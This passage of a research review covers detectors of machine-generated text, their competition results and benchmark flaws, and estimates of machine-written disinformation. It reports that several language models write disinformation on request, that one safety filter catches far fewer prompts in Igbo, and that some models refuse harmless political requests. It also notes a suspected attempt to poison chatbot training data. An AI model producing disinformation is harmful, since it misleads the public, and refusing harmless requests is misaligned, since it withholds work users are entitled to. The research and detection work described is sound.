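| All three | 5.8% | 2.1% |

Detectors trained only on English lost the most performance overall, although they held up well on English itself. Those trained only on Spanish or Russian were weakest on English. Detectors therefore seem most fragile in languages they were not trained on. Training on all three languages gave the smallest average drop in performance, but the difference from training on Spanish or Russian alone was not statistically significant.

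Statistical detectors lost 11.9% on average, compared with 9.0% for fine-tuned detectors and 6.8% for ready-made ones. Most of the ready-made detectors performed poorly to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. When the team pooled the original and altered texts, fine-tuned detectors took the top 17 places. The best of them had an AUC ROC of 0.925, compared with 0.671 for the best statistical detector.

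Macko and colleagues then retrained the multilingual detectors on equal amounts of original and altered text. For a fair comparison, they also retrained detectors without altered text, balancing the classes in the same way. Training on altered text from all eight remaining methods raised the average AUC ROC from 0.907 to 0.929, but on unaltered text the average fell from 0.937 to 0.914.

The benefit also varied by method, with detection improving by about 15% for two of the eight and changing by less than 2% for each of the others. Training on the output of a single method sometimes improved detection of others, but could also make it slightly worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how to defend against known alterations than of how detectors would perform on a new one.

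Macko and Kopál later tested ten detectors on two kinds of altered text in the seven Central European languages of *CEAID*. They had trained the four fine-tuned detectors on unaltered German, Hungarian and Polish texts. One kind of alteration did these detectors no harm, and their AUC ROC even rose by 1% to 2%. The other kind separated them:

| Detector | AUC ROC, original text | AUC ROC, more damaging alteration |
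|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.935 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 0.959 | 0.896 |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.972 | 0.775 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.954 | 0.522 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, statistical | 0.800 | 0.082 |
| Binoculars, statistical | 0.776 | 0.271 |

The two larger fine-tuned models held up best, even without altered text in their training data. They also have a different architecture from mDeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, so size may not fully explain the result. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.082, much worse than guessing, and rated the altered machine text as more human than the human text in 92% of pairs.

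### From SemEval to PAN

Competitions offer a stricter test because the organisers withhold the answers until entrants have submitted their systems. *KInIT at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Spiegel and Macko, 2024) describes the institute's first entry, which came fourth in a multilingual contest. Its accuracy was 95%, less than one percentage point below the winner's.

The system combined two fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models, Falcon and Mistral, with three statistical detectors. The statistical detectors voted first, and their joint result counted as one vote alongside those of Falcon and Mistral. Each component had a separate threshold for every known language. The combination was more accurate than Falcon alone (91%), Mistral alone (90%) or the three statistical detectors together (83%).

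Spiegel and Macko had a slightly better system but did not submit it because they suspected overfitting. They had also trained it on the development texts, where it scored 99.7%. It scored 95.6% on the hidden test. They also suspected overfitting in a set of separate detectors for each language, which scored 98.8% on the development texts. That set did overfit, and its accuracy on the hidden test was 58%. Scores on texts that a detector had already seen could not distinguish the two cases. Spiegel and Macko concluded that they would have needed an external dataset to be confident, and the later recipe uses MIX2k for this purpose.

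Macko adapted the recipe for mdok, the institute's entry in the 2025 Voight-Kampff competition run by PAN, a workshop series on text forensics. Macko trained mdok only on the competition's own data, because the rules of one task forbade anything else, and used MIX2k to choose the version for the binary task of telling human from machine text. In an early version of *mdok of KInIT*, Macko claimed first place only in the other, six-class task, because the organisers had not yet released the binary results. Macko claims first place in both tasks in the final version's abstract, and the final leaderboards in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) confirm this.

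In the binary task, mdok averaged 0.989 over five measures, and the runner-up averaged 0.929. Mdok wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts as machine-written and missed 1.8% of machine texts, while the runner-up missed 10.7%. Only seven of the 24 teams ranked above the organisers' simple word-frequency classifier, which averaged 0.922.

The competition tested detectors on some kinds of unfamiliar text but not others. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* that the organisers included altered texts and held back texts from OpenAI's o1 models until the test. But the training and test sets both consisted of English essays, nineteenth-century fiction and news, largely from the same sources. On MIX2k, mdok classified only 70% of texts correctly, and that figure may be too high because Macko had used MIX2k to choose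 the version. Without the recipe, the same base model, Qwen3-14B, scored nearly perfectly on the competition's validation texts but only 65% on MIX2k, about the same as Binoculars at 64%.

In the six-class task, detectors had to identify how a person and a machine had shared the writing of a text. Besides fully human texts, the classes included human drafts that a machine had polished or continued, machine drafts that a person or another machine had edited, and texts that mixed the two throughout. mdok won with a macro recall of 64%, meaning it correctly identified 64% of texts in the average class. The runner-up reached 62%, and guessing would give 17%. One difficulty was that some classes had few examples. For instance, fewer than 1,400 of the 289,000 training texts were machine drafts edited by a person.

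### From prose to program code

In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) applied the same approach to program code. The training code for the binary task came from algorithm exercises in C++, Python and Java, while the test added other programming languages and other kinds of code. The team fine-tuned a different base model for each task.

| Task | Macro F1 | Random guessing | Unofficial rank |
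|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine | 0.70 | 0.50 | 10th of 81 |
| Human or one of ten generator families | 0.40 | 0.09 | 13th of 34 |
| Human, machine, mixed or disguised machine code | 0.69 | 0.25 | 5th of 32 |

The binary result depended heavily on the threshold. At the default of 0.5, the detector had a macro F1 of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Skurla and colleagues raised the F1 to 0.70 by labelling a text as machine-generated only when the model's score was 1.0. Spiegel and Macko had noticed the same effect after the 2024 contest, where a single Mistral detector with that threshold would have won. They warned that this might be a coincidence, which is less likely now that the effect has appeared on different data. But a detector whose scores mean something different on each new dataset is hard to use without labelled examples.

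### Competition scores and formatting in 2026

Scores at PAN remained high in 2026, when the second-place system averaged 0.974 over the same five measures as the year before, though on a different test. Its developers used small models to select training texts from three datasets. A DeBERTa detector they trained on the same selection averaged only 0.882, so the choice of base model again mattered a great deal.

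The organisers nevertheless regard detection as only a partial solution. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) write that it "has its limits", especially across different kinds of text. They dropped the six-class task and added one on watermarking, in which software places a hidden signal in a text and can later check for it, so the checker does not have to infer the author from style.

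Some high scores may also come from flaws in the benchmarks. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (October 2026), Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of English scientific texts from six widely used sources. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, without using the words themselves. It reached a macro F1 between 0.83 and 0.997.

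Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that formatting largely distinguished human from machine-generated abstracts in three collections from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the generators had returned each abstract mostly as one block. Four formatting features were enough for an AUC ROC of at least 0.94. One of the three collections came from SemEval-2024. The multilingual contest that the institute entered that year also included abstracts, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy did not examine whether formatting affected its results.

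The formatting flaw affected fine-tuned detectors differently depending on their tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, and detectors based on it scored at least 0.995 on the arXiv collections. DeBERTa's tokenizer discards both, and its detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.77. The RoBERTa detectors had learned to recognise line breaks, so when Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested them on four collections without the flaw, their macro F1 fell to 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label.

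Giving all texts the same formatting before training partly fixed the problem. Macro F1 on the four clean collections rose from 0.333 to 0.652, but it fell by 0.225 on the original arXiv collections, where the detectors could no longer use the shortcut. Across all ten collections, the average score on unfamiliar data rose only from 0.662 to 0.692, so formatting explains some failures of transfer but not most. How easily surface features separated a collection's two classes did not predict how badly detectors trained on it would do elsewhere, although ten collections are too few to settle the point.

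Voznyuk and Grabovoy did not test the institute's detectors or benchmarks. Many of those detectors use mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of DeBERTa that probably ignores line breaks, as DeBERTa does. It could still be misled by other accidental differences between human and machine texts, such as the gap in length that Ozaman found in Kazakh.

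## What the detectors reveal about machine-written disinformation

Researchers at KInIT have tested whether language models will write disinformation. They have also used detectors to estimate how much machine-generated text is in the posts that fact-checkers investigate. That estimate is harder to get right than a benchmark score because nobody knows which posts a machine wrote, so researchers can't count the detectors' mistakes.

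### Whether language models will write it

For *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues prompted ten models to write English news articles supporting 20 false narratives, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Each model wrote six articles per narrative, three from a title alone and three from a title and a paragraph of background, for a total of 1,200. Team members read the 840 articles from seven of the models. Falcon refused 35 of its 120 requests and attached a disclaimer to 11 articles, while ChatGPT refused three and attached 12. The other five models did neither. Articles supported the narratives more strongly when the prompt included the background paragraph.

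GPT-4 rated the articles from the remaining three models and counted 42 refusals from Llama 2. But its ratings were unreliable. It found 52 disclaimers in Falcon's articles, while the human readers had found 11. Detectors distinguished the 1,200 articles fairly well from 73 false articles written by people. The best detector, trained on ChatGPT's articles in MULTITuDE, had an AUC ROC of 0.97 and a macro F1 of 0.82, although the team chose the detector's threshold using the same texts they tested it on.

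Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, asked six models to adapt six of these narratives to groups such as students, parents and European conservatives. Each prompt either left out the target group, named it, or described it in detail. Gemma 2 refused about two thirds of its requests, while no other model refused more than about 7%. Refusals became rarer as the prompts became more personal. The team reports rates of 5.2%, 4.5% and 3.5%, but these appear to be shares of all 2,268 texts generated, which would make the rates for each prompt type about 15.6%, 13.5% and 10.5%. Some of the fall may be due to longer prompts rather than personalisation. Three detectors caught 91% of the texts without personalisation and 88% of those with the detailed description.

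Newer models differ widely in how often they comply with requests to write disinformation. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 of them to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed media. They counted a model as complying if its post left the claim as harmful as before or made it worse. Compliance ranged from 9% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Mistral's Ministral 14B, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 45% and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash at 64%. Some of the low scores reflect general caution, since Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of requests about harmless political facts.

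Whether a model complies also seems to depend on the kind of request. Claude Sonnet 5 complied 10% of the time in *InfoOps Bench*, but in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) it refused to write posts for only 13 of 540 false claims. Eight of the ten models in that study never refused.

### Counting machine-generated posts

These tests show what models can be made to write, but not what people use them for. *Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) looked for machine-generated text in existing collections of real posts and articles. Its main source was MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts that match claims professional fact-checkers have examined. The data run to March 2024.

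The team used two detectors fine-tuned from Gemma-2-9b, one on the dataset of the GenAI competition and the other on the training texts of MULTITuDE and MultiSocial. Between 2021 and 2023, the average score rose from 0.27 to 0.36 on the GenAI detector and from 0.04 to 0.05 on the other. From these increases, the team estimated that at least 1.5% to 15% of the 2023 posts were machine-generated. The tenfold range shows that the raw scores are a poor guide to the true share. The GenAI detector averaged 0.27 even on posts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when people presumably wrote nearly all of them.

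To get a more reliable count, Macko and colleagues combined the two detectors. They flagged a post only if one detector gave it the maximum score of 1.0 and the other scored it above zero. In Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, they ignored a score of 1.0 from the GenAI detector because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in labelled data. On MultiSocial, this cautious rule wrongly flagged 1.1% of human posts but missed half of the machine-generated ones.

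The rule flagged 0.93% of MultiClaim posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from early 2024. At about 25,000 posts a year, that is roughly 230 posts in 2021 and 460 in 2023.

Among languages with at least 1,000 posts, Polish had the highest flagged share, at 4.7%, followed by French at 4.2%. By platform, the share was 0.64% on Twitter, 1.29% on Facebook and 1.5% on Instagram. These gaps may reflect differences in how people use language models, or they may reflect detector errors. The rule allows a false positive rate of up to 10% in a single language, so false positives alone could account for the Polish figure. Comparing Polish posts from before and after ChatGPT's release would help separate the two explanations.

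The flags also do not show that machine-generated posts are especially likely to be false. In MultiClaim, the rule flagged 1.36% of posts labelled false and 0.76% of those labelled true, but there were only 786 true posts, so the second figure represents about six posts. In FakeNews, a collection of English articles about US elections, it flagged 3.27% of fake articles and 2.61% of real ones. Macko and colleagues conclude that their results do not show significantly more use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes. A person may also have written a flagged post and then used a model to translate or polish it.

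### Correcting the estimate for 2023

Macko and colleagues say they are "highly confident" that language models generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. They got this figure by multiplying the flagged share, 1.85%, by 0.93, the lowest precision they had measured on labelled data. But that precision comes from MIX, where half the texts are machine-generated, and precision is lower where machine text is rare.

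A standard correction uses the error rates instead. If $\pi$ is the true share of machine-generated posts, the flagged share $f$ consists of the machine posts that the detectors catch and the human posts that they wrongly flag:

$$f=\text{TPR}\times\pi+\text{FPR}\times(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true share gives:

$$\pi=\frac{f-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

With the error rates from MultiSocial, the result for 2023 is:

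$$\pi=\frac{0.0185-0.0108}{0.4988-0.0108}=0.016$$

So about 1.6% of the posts would be machine-generated, or 158 in every 10,000. The detectors would catch 79 of these and wrongly flag 106 human-written posts, for a precision of 43%. The corrected figure is close to 1.7% only because two errors in the original calculation nearly cancel out. It overstates how many flags are correct and leaves out the machine-generated posts that the detectors miss.

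Other labelled collections give very different answers:

| Error rates from | FPR | TPR | Corrected share, 2021 | Corrected share, 2023 | Rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULTITuDE | 0.93% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| MultiSocial | 1.08% | 49.9% | −0.3% | 1.6% | 1.9 |
| GenAI | 0.25% | 51.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 1.8 |
| SemEval | 5.79% | 98.5% | −5.2% | −4.2% | 1.0 |
| MIX | 4.76% | 69.2% | −5.9% | −4.5% | 1.4 |

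A negative share is impossible, so the error rates from SemEval and MIX cannot apply to these posts. MultiSocial is the closest match, since it also contains social media posts in many languages, but one of the two detectors was trained on posts from the same collection, so its error rates are probably lower there than they would be elsewhere. MULTITuDE and GenAI have the same problem. If the detectors' actual false positive rate on the 2023 posts were 1.85%, every flag could be a mistake and the true share could be zero.

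### Why the rise is stronger evidence

The change since 2021 depends much less on the choice of error rates. If these stay the same in both years, the false positive rate drops out of the top of the fraction:

$$\pi_{2023}-\pi_{2021}=\frac{f_{2023}-f_{2021}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

All five collections then give a rise of between 1.0 and 1.9 percentage points, including the two that give impossible levels. The increase from about 230 to 460 flagged posts is also unlikely to be due to chance. It came when ChatGPT made language models easy to use.

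The weak point in comparing the two years is the assumption that the detectors made mistakes at the same rate in both. A rise of 0.92 percentage points in the false positive rate would explain the whole increase. Such a rise is plausible, because the rate ranges from 0.25% to 5.79% across the labelled collections. Human posts may have changed in subject or length, or more of the posts may have come from languages and platforms where the detectors make more mistakes. Recalculating the figures with the same mix of languages and platforms in each year would test the second possibility.

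A sample of tweets about the 2024 US election provides a partial check, since it covers one platform and one broad subject. The share flagged as machine-generated rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November, and also rose among English tweets alone. The November tweets come from only the first six days of the month, around the election, so they may differ from earlier ones in other ways.

The true positive rate may have changed too. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, Macko (2026) tested three of the institute's detectors on 17,280 texts that 16 open models wrote for social media in ten languages. The detectors caught 77% on average but only 37% of the English texts from Gemma 3 27B, one of the best models in the test at adapting texts to an audience. After Macko removed refusals and garbled output, the detectors caught 93% of texts that did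 not suit the intended platform at all and 67% of those that suited it best. If people spreading disinformation switch to better models, the flagged share will understate the growth.

### The dispute over impact

More machine-generated posts may not mislead more people. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI are "overblown" because demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet most people see few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of the misinformation.

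Simon, Altay and Mercier apply similar reasoning to quality and personalisation. They argue that most people rely on mainstream news and so would rarely encounter more convincing misinformation. Because misleading content is so rare, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to outweigh the gains in reliable content. Personalised messages still have to reach their targets, and language models do little to lower the cost of reaching them. Simon and Altay later made the same case about elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

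Later evidence on persuasion is less favourable to this view. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic demographic information about its opponent. But the participants had agreed to take part, so the result is weak evidence of whether a propagandist could get anyone's attention.

*Misinformation reloaded?* relies mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. Lucas, Maung Maung and colleagues argue in *The Longtail Impact of Generative AI on Disinformation* that the greatest harm may occur during high-impact events and in places with few resources. Two of them, Jason Lucas and Dongwon Lee, also worked on *Beyond Speculation*. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) found support for this concern when they asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to write articles making the same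 false claims in eight languages. Llama complied with 68% of requests in English about claims from the United States, but with at least 97% of requests in Nepali, regardless of the claims' region. A safety filter that flagged 43% of the English prompts caught only 9% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. However, GPT-4o refused more often in Igbo than in most other languages, so less-resourced languages did not always have weaker protection.

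The flagged shares in *Beyond Speculation* do not clearly support either side. The paper's highest shares in MultiClaim are for Polish and French, which are hardly neglected languages. In FIGNEWS, a set of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, the rule flagged over 10% of French posts but under 0.5% of those in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. Detectors may miss more machine-generated text in some languages, and in Arabic the rule did not count one detector's most confident predictions. The study also counts posts rather than views, which matter more to the argument about demand.

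Disclosed influence operations show that states use generative AI. Quelle and colleagues cite reports by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks disinformation, that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video during the 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel. Text detectors would miss that material. Quelle and colleagues also describe Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers suspect that the network is trying to influence chatbots through their training data. If so, the argument that few people seek out misinformation would be less reassuring, because chatbot users could encounter the network's claims without visiting its sites. These examples show the intent and scale of such operations, but not how many people changed their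 minds.

*Industrialized Deception* (2026) gives a more worrying assessment than Simon and his co-authors do. It reports that specialists see a risk of "synthetic consensus", a false impression that many people agree. A few accounts could create this impression by publishing many differently worded posts, even if no single post were very persuasive.

### Detectors in practical use

Journalists can use the institute's detectors in their browsers. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool within a Chrome extension that has more than 140,000 users. A user submits the address of an article or post, and the tool extracts its text and images, searches for earlier fact-checks and looks for signs such as persuasion techniques. It also runs a set of detectors from the MULTITuDE study to estimate whether a machine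 wrote the text. It places each sentence in one of four categories, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated", and shows an overall percentage on a gauge.

Milner and colleagues cite MULTITuDE's best macro F1, 0.848, as evidence of high accuracy. But the detector that achieved this score had a false positive rate of 26%, so where machine-generated articles are rare, most of the articles it flagged would be human-written. Ozaman's Kazakh detector wrongly flagged more human text when the excerpts were short, so single sentences are probably even harder to judge.

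The tool's description also says that its classifier covers only machine text meant for malicious purposes, such as spreading misinformation. But the classifier was trained on ordinary news articles, so it has no basis for judging intent. A high score is a reason to look more closely at an article's source, but not evidence that the article is false. In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checking conference, users gave the assistant an average satisfaction score of 3.56 out of 5, which reflects how useful they found it, not how accurate it is.

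The fine-tuning method behind mdok has proved useful for other kinds of text classification. Macko, Debnath and Simko (2026) adapted it in *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* to detect polarising posts in 22 languages. They added altered copies of some training posts, including some in capitals and some with letters replaced by lookalikes from other scripts, so that the system would depend less on a post's appearance. Macro F1 for telling polarising posts from others ranged from 0.63 in Khmer to 0.92 in Chinese. The system came first in Italian but ranked near the bottom in Amharic and Persian. It did much worse at identifying the type of polarisation and how a post expressed it.

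The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach to identifying machine-generated text by requiring providers to label it. Under Article 50, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material are exempt, so a post polished with AI may carry no mark. People or organisations that publish machine-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. As adopted, the act applies these duties from August 2026. They are hard to enforce against propagandists who run open models on their own computers because, as Macko notes, the provider has no control over how they use the models.
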